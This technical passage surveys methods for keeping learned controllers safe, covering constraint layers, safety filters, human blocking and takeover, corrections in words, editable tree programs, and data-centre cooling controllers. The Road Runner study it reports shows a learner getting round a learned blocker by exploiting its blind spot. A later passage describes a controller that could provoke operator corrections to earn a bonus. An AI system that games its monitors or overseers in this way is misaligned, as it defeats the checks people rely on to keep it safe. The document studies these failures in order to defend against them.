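Oh and colleagues recommend training and running the learner with the most permissive filter available. For plants with few state variables, engineers can compute the largest safe set and come close to the perfect filter. For larger plants, they can give a predictive filter a longer horizon, which lets it certify more states but requires more computation at each step. A trained network can also approximate the largest safe set, but its errors may let unsafe commands through, as they did in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

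## Limits built into the network itself

A safety filter corrects a network's commands from outside. Engineers can instead make the correction the network's last step, so that every command satisfies their limits whatever the weights are. If the correction is a formula, the training program can calculate how changing a weight would change the corrected command, so the network can learn to perform well within the limits.

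### Fuzzy rules inside fixed bounds

Between 2004 and 2007, Kurd and Kelly developed the safety critical artificial neural network (SCANN), designed to satisfy their own safety criteria. They built it from an existing type of network that represents what it learns as fuzzy rules, which engineers can read (Kurd and Kelly, 2007, *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*).

A fuzzy rule can apply partly. A fuzzy controller for the tank might have two rules:

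- If the level is low, pump 5.
- If the level is high, pump 1.

Suppose level 4 counts as fully low, level 10 as fully high, and levels in between as a mixture. Level 7 is half low and half high, so the controller averages the two rates and pumps at a rate of 3. Training can then adjust the rates.

In SCANN, engineers set the bounds on learning through hazard analysis. Before installing the network, they work out by hand which outputs could cause a hazard and restrict the network to the others. For the tank, they might fix the meanings of "low" and "high" and let training set any rate from 3 to 5 for a low level and from 0 to 2 for a high one. Between levels 4 and 10, the command then can't exceed 7 − x/2. That is never more than 12 − x, so the tank can't overflow whatever rates the network learns. This guarantee matters because Kurd and Kelly wanted the network to keep learning in service,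 when nobody could test each new version.

Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, tried this on a simulated jet engine. The right settings change as an engine wears, and the network could adapt while staying within its bounds. They report that the network was more cost-efficient than conventional control. They also took this application through the whole process, from hazard analysis to safety argument. Because the engine was simulated, the study did not show how reliable the network would be in flight.

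Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, later described two weaknesses. One is that engineers can't practically work out such bounds for a controller with several inputs. They can draw an upper and a lower bound on a graph for one input, but for four inputs, each divided into ten ranges, they would need 10,000 pairs of bounds.

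Fixed bounds can also stop being appropriate. Jet engines can surge, which means the airflow becomes unstable and can reduce thrust or destroy the engine. For normal flight, Kurd and colleagues set a surge margin of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature limit of 813 °C. For an aircraft about to collide, they lower the margin to 1% and raise the temperature limit to 1,730 °C, because the aircraft needs as much thrust as possible. A network confined to the normal bounds couldn't provide that thrust. Changing the bounds in flight might make the output jump, so engineers would have to smooth the transition.

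### Correcting the output with a formula

Newer methods use ordinary networks and put the limits in a final layer. *HardNet* (2024) does this for limits that are linear in the commands, such as a limit on the total flow from several pumps. Let f be the list of commands that the network would send without the layer, and let y be the corrected list. The limits are

b_l ≤ Ay ≤ b_u.

Each row of A defines a quantity to limit, and b_l and b_u contain the lowest and highest permitted values. All three can depend on the plant's state.

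The correction follows in four steps:

1. Calculate Af, which gives the limited quantities before correction.
2. Calculate any excess, ReLU(Af − b_u), and any shortfall, ReLU(b_l − Af). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a quantity within its limits has neither.
3. Look for a change d in the commands that removes both, so that Ad = ReLU(b_l − Af) − ReLU(Af − b_u).
4. Choose the smallest such change by multiplying the right-hand side by A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, the pseudoinverse of A.

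The corrected output is therefore

P(f) = f + A⁺[ReLU(b_l − Af) − ReLU(Af − b_u)].

Because AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying by A shows that each limited quantity keeps its original value if that value was permitted and otherwise moves to the nearest bound. This holds for every f, so it doesn't depend on the weights.

Suppose two pumps share a supply of 6 units per step, and the network's raw output is (5, 3). Here A = (1 1), so the total is 8, which exceeds the supply by 2. A⁺ gives each pump half of any correction, so the layer subtracts 1 from each output and sends (4, 2).

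The formula requires the rows of A to be independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, so there can't be more two-sided limits than commands. If engineers also want to keep each pump between 0 and 5, they have three limits on two commands, and the total is the sum of the two pump commands. The formula would have to reduce the total by 2 without changing either pump, which is impossible. A more general pseudoinverse returns a compromise of (4.33, 2.33), but its total of 6.67 still exceeds the limit.

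Even when the formula works, it may not give the nearest permitted commands. With limits only on the total and the first pump, the rows are independent. The first pump's rate of 5 is within its limit, so the formula leaves it unchanged and takes the whole reduction from the second pump. The result is (5, 1), although (4, 2) is closer to (5, 3).

In principle, the layer doesn't prevent the network from learning a good controller. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) restates the theorem that if ordinary networks can approximate every continuous function, networks with the layer can approximate every continuous function that satisfies the limits. This holds because the layer leaves permitted commands unchanged and changes nearly permitted ones only slightly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a good controller.

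*HardNet* also describes a version for any convex set of permitted commands, meaning that every weighted average of two permitted commands is also permitted. This version has to run an optimisation solver for each command, which takes longer than evaluating a formula.

### Training with the correction in place

Suppose the first pump's job is more urgent, so the best permitted commands are (5, 1). A network trained without the layer might learn to send (5, 3). If engineers add the layer afterwards, it changes these commands to (4, 2), which is safe but not the best. If the network is trained with the layer, it still gets only the reward for (4, 2) when it outputs (5, 3), and training can shift its raw output towards (6, 2), which the layer turns into (5, 1).

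In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw a larger effect with a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past three obstacles. When they added their correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. When they trained the network with the correction, the robot arrived near the goal without a collision.

Building the correction into the network also avoids the trouble PPO had learning from commands corrected by a filter, because the network now outputs the corrected commands itself. However, training has to add any random variation for exploration before the layer, or the resulting commands may break the limits.

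### More limits than commands

CAffNet accepts any number of linear limits. When the raw output breaks one, it works as follows:

1. List every combination of limits, with at most as many limits in each combination as there are commands.
2. For each combination, move the raw output to a point where the commands exactly meet those limits.
3. Discard every point that breaks any of the other limits.
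4. Choose the remaining point closest to the raw output.

The two pumps with a shared supply and rates from 0 to 5 have five one-sided limits, which give 15 combinations. The nearest point to (5, 3) that uses exactly the whole supply is (4, 2). The nearest point with the first pump at exactly 5 is (5, 3) itself, which the layer discards because it exceeds the supply. Meeting both limits exactly gives (5, 1). Both (4, 2) and (5, 1) are permitted, but (4, 2) is closer to (5, 3).

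A second trained network can move a point along the boundary in step 2, for example from (4, 2) to (5, 1) if that earns more reward. Zhao and colleagues proved that at least one point always remains after step 3 if some command satisfies all the limits.

The method was tested on 1,000 optimisation problems, each with five unknowns, five inequalities and three equations that the answer had to satisfy exactly. The problems were chosen to have more limits than HardNet can handle. The penalised network has no correction layer.

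| Method | Average objective (lower is better) | Equations broken | Time for 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −0.349 | 0% | 25.7 s |
| Penalised network | −0.176 | 100% | 0.001 s |
| HardNet | −0.318 | 99.98% | 0.002 s |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0% | 1.3 s |
| CAffNet with fewer combinations | −0.343 | 0% | 0.7 s |

HardNet's violations were small, at most 0.014 on average over five training runs, but CAffNet had none and came closer to the best objective. A transformer-based version of CAffNet also satisfied every limit but scored only −0.158, worse than the penalised network, so the layer enforces the limits without ensuring that the network performs its task well.

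On the robot task, CAffNet again broke no limits, while HardNet and the penalised network each broke 2.6%. But CAffNet's average cost, mostly a measure of how far the robot was from its goal, was almost twice theirs. Part of this gap arose because CAffNet steered the robot around obstacles, while the other controllers drove it into them.

Two points can also be equally close to the raw output. A small change in the plant's state may then make CAffNet switch from one to the other, so the command jumps. Zhao and colleagues say that the plant stays safe despite the jumps, but engineers may still need to check that the pumps or motors can follow them.

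### Limits that are not linear

Many limits are nonlinear. Suppose a pump's power is the square of its rate u and must not exceed 9. For one pump, engineers can rewrite this as u ≤ 3, but when several commands interact, there may be no simple formula for the correction.

*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) approximates the curved limit with a straight line at the current output, corrects the output as if that line were the limit, and repeats. Starting from a rate of 5, the power is 25, which is 16 above the limit. At that point, the power rises by 10 per unit of rate, so the correction is 1.6 and the new rate is 3.4. The next two rounds give 3.02 and 3.0001. The rate gets very close to 3 but stays slightly too high.

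Goertzen and colleagues make each step somewhat smaller than in this example:

y_next = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r(y).

Here r(y) lists how far the output y is outside each limit, J contains the derivatives of the limited quantities, and I is the identity matrix. The positive number ε shortens the steps and lets the output move towards or away from limits it already satisfies. Without this movement, the correction can get stuck before it reaches a permitted output.

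They proved that the violation shrinks towards zero by at least a fixed proportion in each round. The proof assumes that some permitted output exists, that the limits vary smoothly, that the violated limits don't become nearly redundant, and that ε is large enough.

In a test of HardNet++, a network planned ten steps of a simulated robot's route around an obstacle. Each plan had 50 numbers and 80 limits, 30 of which required it to obey the robot's equations of motion. After 500 rounds of correction, the plans' objective value (lower is better) was 1.4% above the best plan's on average and 18% above it in the worst of 100 cases. The average gap was 25% for a network penalised for breaking the limits and 14% for DC3, an earlier correction method. DC3 obeyed the equations of motion exactly, but its largest violation of the obstacle limit was more than ten times that of HardNet++.

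HardNet++ still broke some limits slightly. The largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058, compared with 0.209 for the penalised network. Engineers can allow for such errors by making a curved limit slightly stricter than necessary, but to call it a hard limit they need to know how large the errors can be. They can't add such a margin to equations that have to hold exactly.

### Separate sets of permitted commands

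Some pumps can be off or run at 2 to 5 units per step, but can't run at 1. The permitted rates form two separate pieces, so the average of two permitted rates may not be permitted. A vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side but not drive through it has the same problem.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) divides the permitted outputs into pieces, each defined by linear limits. A second network, the classifier, estimates how far the raw output is from each piece. A solver then moves the output to the nearest point of the chosen piece. For a raw pump rate of 1.2, the distances are 1.2 to "off" and 0.8 to the running range, so the pump runs at 2.

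The classifier can estimate the distances wrongly without making the command unsafe. If it chose "off" in this example, the pump would do less useful work, but the command would still be permitted. But the method requires at least one piece to contain a permitted output in every state.

### From command limits to state limits

A network that always keeps the pump rate between 0 and 5 can still flood a nearly full tank. HardNet's bounds can depend on the state, so for the ordinary tank engineers can easily prevent this by setting the upper bound to 5 or 12 − x, whichever is smaller.

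For the late pump, the bound has to come from a control-invariant set. The barrier certificate for this tank already provides one, along with the bound 14 − x − c, where c is the command sent but not yet carried out. The network always has a permitted command inside the set but may have none outside it. At level 10 with c = 5, the bound is −1, which no pump rate satisfies, and the guarantee no longer applies.

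Finding the set is the difficult part for larger plants. Chung and Kousik find it for plants whose equations are linear within each of several regions. They work backwards from the safe states to find all combinations of state and command that lead into them. These combinations form pieces with linear limits. Once the current state is known, only limits on the command remain, and ShardNet can enforce them. For the late pump, one limit is x + c + u ≤ 14, which becomes u ≤ 3 when the level is 8 and a command of 3 is on its way.

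Engineers can also train a network to mark the safe states. It has to be a ReLU network, so that the states it marks also form pieces with linear boundaries. Chung and Kousik verify the marked set and retrain the network if the check fails. Earlier checks sometimes rejected safe states, which shrank the set more than necessary. Chung and Kousik added an exact check and obtained safe sets more than three times as large as those of an earlier method.

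ShardNet was tested on a simulated object that speeds up and slows down along a line, and it kept the object safe in every test from the verified sets. Its loss, a measure of how badly it did the task, was about a third of the loss of a method that retrains an unsafe network until it passes verification. The object's state has only two variables, position and speed, so these results don't show how well ShardNet works on systems with more variables.

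### Control-invariant layers with a learned backup

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, a method that avoids computing the whole set. It starts with a small base set of states in which a simple controller provably keeps the plant safe, then trains two networks, one after the other.

One network learns to be a backup controller that brings the plant into the base set quickly without breaking a limit. The states from which it succeeds within a fixed time form a larger control-invariant set. Engineers don't have to verify this network, because the method simulates it from the current state. If training produces a poor backup, the set is smaller but still safe.

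Suppose the base set for the late pump contains levels up to 8 with a pending command of at most 2. A backup that always pumps 2 keeps the level constant after the next step, so it succeeds only if that level is at most 8. A backup that shuts off the pump can start from a next level of 10, because the tank then drains to 8. With this second backup, the main controller can use levels up to 10 instead of 8.

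The main controller learns its task with a control-invariant layer as the last layer of its network. At every step, this layer simulates the backup controller and calculates limits on the command that would keep the backup able to recover. The limits are linear in the command, and a solver finds the command that satisfies them and is nearest to the one the network proposed. Unlike model predictive shielding, which replaces an unsafe command completely, the layer changes the command only as much as necessary.

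Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle keeping to its lane and a simulated drone flying a vertical loop. The controllers never broke a limit and outperformed all the comparison methods. The drone has ten state variables, too many for methods that compute the largest safe set on a grid.

The proof assumes that engineers know the plant's equations exactly and that nothing disturbs the plant at random. The effect of a command on the plant's rate of change must be linear, and the controller has to update fast enough to stay safe between steps. Every run must also start inside the set.

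### Computing time and changing limits

| Method | Work for each command | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet | One small matrix formula | Independent linear limits |
| CAffNet | The same kind of formula for many combinations of limits | Linear limits that some command satisfies |
| HardNet++ | Repeated corrections, 500 in the test | Smooth limits, and a tolerance for small violations |
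| ShardNet | A classifier and a solver | A permitted command in at least one piece |
| PS2-RL | A simulation of the backup and a solver | An exact plant model and a proven base set |

The amount of computation can grow quickly. With 20 limits and five commands, CAffNet has to evaluate 21,699 combinations of limits. Its shorter version omits most of the smaller combinations but still leaves 15,524. Zhao and colleagues measured CAffNet's running times on a powerful graphics processor, which a pump controller is unlikely to have.

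As with a filter, engineers can change a limit without retraining. If the shared supply for the two pumps falls from 6 to 5, they change one number and the network's outputs immediately stay within the new limit. The network may perform less well, because it was trained with the old one. Like a filter, a built-in layer fails when an outlet clogs, unless engineers know about the clog and tighten the bound.

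A built-in layer also runs on the same computer as the rest of the network, so one fault could disable both. Engineers can guard against this by training with the layer and then repeating its calculation in a separate filter. If the layer and the filter both work correctly, the filter never has to change a command.

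## Teaching a controller by intervention, correction and editing

A built-in layer or a filter needs each limit as a formula, such as a pump rate of at most 12 − x. Operators often recognise a wrong command without being able to write such a formula. They can still instruct the controller by blocking the command, taking over, saying what went wrong or, if the controller is a readable program, changing its code.

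### Blocking dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether a controller could learn by trial and error without making a single serious mistake. They tried the following method on three Atari video games:

1. A person watches the learner play a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. If the next action would cause a catastrophe, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty.
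2. A second network, the blocker, learns from these records which actions the person would block.
3. The blocker takes over from the person, and training continues at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker does the job of a safety filter. It needs no model of the plant, but it also comes without a proof.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Learners overseen by the person and then by the blocker caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other learners, including a learner that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

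The third game, Road Runner, went less well. The player is a bird chased by a coyote, and the catastrophe was dying on the first level. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of that level, which can earn more points than moving on. The first blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner, where the blocker did not detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's training data, which reduced the average rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. That is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but still one death every 10,000 frames. Reinforcement learning may eventually find any error in a blocker that leads to more reward.

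Penalties without blocking made catastrophes rare but never eliminated them. In Pong, even a learner that had mastered the game kept attempting the forbidden move about once in 80 games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and random choice of actions. The network seems to have forgotten the danger during long periods without a catastrophe, so the blocker has to stay on as long as the controller is learning.

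### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per example × 120 examples). Examples were frequent because a beginner constantly attempts the forbidden move. After the learner had been trained to avoid it, an example appeared only about once every 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from a learner that careful would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, so a blocker takes longer to train when the controller is already safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly ledges in many different rooms, the estimated time is at least a year.

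They also chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. The operator of the tank would have to act earlier, because the pump responds late.

Calling a person only for the decisions that matter would save time. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) identifies these decisions using a safety margin, the number of random actions a controller could take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen threshold. The paper reports that in the Atari game Beamrider, a person who looked only at the 5% of moments with the smallest margins could prevent 47% of the losses. For a game, that is a good use of the person's time, but more than half of the losses would remain.

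### Taking over from a real robot

To block an action, an operator only has to judge that it is unsafe. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders points out that this is often easier than specifying the best action. An operator who takes over must also supply a better action, but the controller can then learn from it.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained real robot arms this way with a method called HIL-SERL. The operator first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises, and the operator takes control with a 3D mouse whenever it gets stuck or runs into trouble. The training program stores the operator's commands both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. It draws half of every training batch from each set, so it uses corrections more often than ordinary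 experience. A separate low-level controller keeps the robot's movements safe while the network tries new actions.

The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took six. By the end of training, the operator no longer had to intervene. The robots succeeded in all of their test runs, usually 100 per task. Controllers that only imitated people, mostly with the same amount of human data, had an average success rate of 49.7%.

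Takeovers mattered most on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, reinforcement learning succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card task and 0% on the car dashboard task. But it reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan, which happens too fast for an operator to correct. A hundred successes in a row, though impressive for a robot, show only that the failure rate is probably below 3% per run.

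Since then, researchers have tried to reduce the operator's work. *UniIntervene* (2026) detects when the robot's prospects keep getting worse and starts a recovery movement learned in advance. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a scheduler that chooses between the learning controller, a return to a demonstrated path, and a program of task-specific movements. They compared four methods on five real tasks, with 60 test runs per task. AutoSERL, in the second row, guides the robot from a single demonstration.

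| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 84% | 54% |
| AutoSERL | 74% | 14% |
| UniIntervene | 84% | 19% |
| UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |

The last method took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. HIL-SERL did worse here than in its own paper, perhaps because it had less time. In that paper, it trained for 2.5 hours on a similar USB task, while the USB task here took about half an hour.

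The 0.8% also understates how much help the robot received, because automatic assistance controlled about 55% of the steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, success fell to zero on both tasks they checked. Preparing that program therefore replaces some of the operator's work.

### When people step in

Many training methods assume that people intervene when the robot's current action is bad, and that they then do something close to ideal. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Q-OIL* by recording eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. People's corrections were also worse than their own full demonstrations, and the finished controller tended to choose other actions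 with a higher expected reward. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the controller had learned to grasp it from the right.

Intervening only when progress stalls is a poor way to prevent accidents. A tank that is going to overflow makes steady progress until its level passes the target, so the operator would step in too late.

Because the corrections are imperfect, Teegavarapu and colleagues treat them as suggestions and add a bonus to the reward for corrected actions. But if the controller earns a bonus when an operator shuts the pump at level 9.5, reinforcement learning also credits the earlier commands that led there. The controller could then learn to fill the tank to 9.5 to be corrected and earn the bonus. To prevent this, they keep two estimates of future reward, using the one with the bonus to choose actions and the one without it to value everything that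 follows. They report success rates 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods.

Operators also need to know when not to intervene. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected training. It recommends that operators complete the first three to five attempts for the robot, then let it explore until time runs out, and demonstrate the whole task again only after five failures in a row, though it acknowledges that they can't follow this strictly. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly finishing the task for the robot, especially early on, because the controller then overestimates its chances of success.

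### Corrections in words

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested how far one sentence can correct such a network without retraining it. A person watches the robot fail and writes a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and software makes a small adjustment to the robot's commands during that window.

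After a real robot's base was moved, it began to miss its grasps. One corrective sentence for each failing set of ten trials raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 trials in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new one. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero. A push can fix only errors of distance, force or timing, which accounted for less than a quarter of the failing instructions in simulation. In most of the others, the robot had misunderstood the instruction or picked the wrong object.

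*RoboThink* (2026) found the same limit. Feedback about the motion corrected a drifting arm but not a misunderstood instruction, which the system had to rewrite. When it did so partway through a task, the robot succeeded in only 7% of runs, because it was already in a position from which it had never learned the new task. It succeeded in 91% when it first retraced its movements. Engineers can use that remedy only where a plant can return to an earlier state, so it could restore the level in a tank but not undo a spill.

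Corrections can do more when the controller is a program. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write robot programs and revise them after comments such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". After up to five practice runs with an expert's corrections, the programs succeeded in 81% of runs across eight real tasks. When another AI model wrote the corrections, the average was 38%. The better of two vision-language-action models succeeded in 36% of runs, but it received no corrections.

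The person may also be wrong about the facts. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes treating a correction as a hypothesis until observations confirm or contradict it. If an operator said that the tank's outlet was clear, the controller could shut the pump and measure how fast the level fell.

### Editing a tree program

Kohler and colleagues built INTERPRETER to turn a trained network into a program that people can edit by hand. It fits a decision tree to the network with DAgger or a weighted version of it. The tree's tests can use the difference between two measurements, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, so a small tree can follow boundaries that would otherwise take many tests. INTERPRETER then writes the tree as if-else statements in Python. Kohler's team edited the resulting programs for three Atari games.

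In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards it for killing enemies. The network learned to ignore the divers it had collected, and the program copied from it did the same. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that makes the submarine go up if it has a diver. The submarine then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of runs, up from 18.6%. A reader can also see from the program that the edit is risky, because the new line comes first and so overrides every later rule while the submarine has a diver, including any rules for dodging enemies.

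One of the six tests in the Pong program used the opponent's height on the screen instead of the ball's. In normal play the two are 99.9% correlated, so the mistake had no visible effect. In a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, controllers that rely on the opponent do badly. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's in that test, without any retraining, prevented the drop in performance in the modified game and left performance in the normal game unchanged. The researchers had to inspect the controller before they could instruct it, because scores from the normal game would never have revealed the fault.

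For Tennis, no single tree of up to 64 nodes could match the network. Kohler and colleagues made one 32-node program for each side of the net and joined them with a test of which side the player was on, and this combination beat the single trees.

They made all three edits themselves. Nineteen machine learning practitioners rated the Pong program as easier to interpret and adjust than programs from three other methods, but their ratings don't show that they could have made the right change. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes an interface that would allow a more direct test. People play alongside an AI teammate, then add or remove conditions in its decision tree or change its actions, and play again.

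### Whether a correction carries over

Ideally, an operator would have to correct each mistake only once. But the push that Kwon and colleagues add works for one task and one setup, and the network learns nothing from it.

Chen and colleagues save each correction as a short rule or piece of code, which the language model reads before it writes the next program. Six participants first taught a robot to place a cup upright on a table. The robot then had to place a box upright on a shelf without further correction. Without the saved corrections, it failed for all six participants. With them, it succeeded for four. Both failures were with participants who had given only one correction. When participants could also correct the robot during the second task, the saved corrections reduced the average number of corrections from 4.67 to 0.83.

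Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, collected 224 corrections from 20 people on 20 simulated tasks. A language model then grouped related corrections, merged them and discarded any that conflicted with code that had worked. Success on five new tasks rose from about 30% to 78%, but was only 42% without the language model step. A real robot arm reached 88% on the same tasks, but people could correct it up to five times per attempt.

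These tasks resembled the ones people had corrected. A correction can also stop working when the surroundings change. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people taught a simulated arm preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The arm could behave correctly straight after a correction and then show a new fault in a changed scene.

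### Damage to other behaviour

A correction applied too widely can spoil behaviour that was already right. When Christie and colleagues skipped the grouping step, the robot retrieved corrections unrelated to pouring from a can, and succeeded at that task in 40% of runs instead of 100%.

Kwon and colleagues give a formula for the trade-off. If a controller fails with probability p, and a correction rescues a share ρ of the failures but breaks a share β of the successes, the success rate changes by

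pρ − (1 − p)β.

In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. It failed in 9 of 50 runs. Applying a correction to every run turned 5 of the failures into successes but 8 of the 41 successes into failures, so the success rate fell from 82% to 76%. The paper's overall simulation results exclude this damage because they come from correcting only runs that had already failed. The formula also shows that corrections are riskier for good controllers, because they have few failures to fix and many successes to lose.

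Retraining a network can do far more damage. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a simulated robot learned new tasks from demonstrations and succeeded at them 93% of the time, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and it no longer succeeded at six of them at all. Better training can prevent most of this loss. On another sequence of robot tasks, *ACCRUE* (2026) kept average success at 96%, compared with 61% for a method that only replays old experience.

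### Finding the damage and undoing it

Engineers would miss all of these failures if they checked only the situation they had corrected. For the tank, they could record the controller's command at every level from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, retrain the controller to shut the pump at 9.5, and list every level at which retraining changed the command. If the controller now also pumps 3 instead of 5 at level 4, the list will show it. Larger plants have too many states to check them all, so engineers have to choose a sample, which should include the rare states from the hazard analysis.

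Engineers also need to rerun whole tasks, because a small change in one command can lead the plant into different states later. The microwave example shows why these runs should include tasks the controller could already do. The two versions of Pong show why engineers should vary the conditions too. After any change to the network, they have to repeat earlier proofs about it.

*RoboThink* tests how a robot model responds to corrections in words by giving it the opposite correction. One existing model moved the same way whether the feedback described a drift or its opposite, so it was reacting to the presence of the text, not its meaning.

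Engineers will want to remove a correction that turns out to be harmful. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) tested this with simulated users, one of them harmful, whose corrections had reduced a robot arm's success rate from 92% to 60%. If a user's commands had completely replaced the robot's, engineers could undo that user's influence by replaying the training updates without that user's corrections, provided they had logged the order of the updates and the random seeds. If the user and the robot had shared control, no method worked, because other people's later corrections were partly responses to what the robot had learned from that user. In an edited program, engineers can delete the line they added, but they still have to check any later edits that relied on it.

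## Learned controllers in service: cooling plants and a test aircraft

Engineers who use learned controllers to run real equipment usually combine several of these techniques. The cooling plants of data centres and large buildings are among the best-documented examples, because neural networks have chosen their commands for months at a time. The US Air Force has gone further by letting learned controllers fly a modified fighter jet, with human pilots on board ready to take over.

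### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But applying the recommendations by hand took too much work, so Google let the system send its commands directly.

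Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of commands would affect energy use, and the system looks for the combination that uses the least energy within the safety limits. Gasparik and colleagues count eight safety mechanisms, including these:

- The system estimates its confidence in each possible command and drops those with low confidence.
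- It checks the chosen command against a list of limits that the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system then checks the command again, against its own limits.
- Operators can switch the system off at any time, and the plant's conventional rules take over.

Google also kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The system reduced energy use per unit of cooling by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. Gasparik and colleagues say it improved because it had more data. However, they measured the savings against the plants' own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the gain.

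### BCOOLER's forecasts

A later version, BCOOLER, ran the cooling at two sites that Google did not own: a university and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes it in enough detail to follow a single decision.

Both sites have a chiller plant, which cools water for the air conditioning. Chillers are large refrigeration machines that take heat out of the water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Normally, hand-written rules from the equipment supplier, Trane, determine which machines run and at what settings.

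BCOOLER takes in 50 measurements and sets 12 commands, such as the number of cooling towers in use and the temperature of the water leaving each chiller. A network takes the measurements and one possible combination of commands and makes 25 forecasts for the next 15 minutes, rather than outputting commands directly. One forecast is of energy use, and each of the other 24 is of the highest or lowest value that a measurement with a limit will reach.

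Ten copies of this network make every forecast. They have the same design but start from different random weights and see the training data in a different order. BCOOLER uses their average, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which is large when the ten disagree. Every five minutes it does the following:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of commands, all of which satisfy the 59 limits on commands.
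2. It makes the 25 forecasts for each combination.
3. It discards every combination for which μ + ασ exceeds the limit on some measurement. The number α sets how much weight to give to disagreement.
4. From the rest, it usually chooses the combination with the lowest μ + ασ for energy.
5. If no combination is left, it hands control back to Trane's rules.

The 59 action limits always hold, because BCOOLER never considers a command that breaks one. The 24 state limits hold only if the forecasts are good enough, and only for the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER doesn't compute a control-invariant set, so a later violation may still be unavoidable.

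Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 44 °F (about 7 °C), α is 2, and BCOOLER is comparing three combinations. The numbers are invented.

| Combination | Energy forecast | Temperature forecast (°F) | Temperature, μ + 2σ | Energy, μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 5 | 43 ± 0.8 | 44.6 | 310 |
| B | 320 ± 15 | 42.5 ± 0.5 | 43.5 | 350 |
| C | 340 ± 2 | 42 ± 0.3 | 42.6 | 344 |

BCOOLER rejects A because 44.6 is above the limit, although its average forecast is only 43. B and C both pass. B has the lower average energy forecast, but BCOOLER chooses C because B's forecast is less certain.

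In 5% of decisions, BCOOLER explores to collect more varied data. When exploring, it favours combinations with a low μ − ασ for energy. This value is 290 for B and 336 for C, so it would probably choose B. It still can't choose A, because the filter removes A before exploration.

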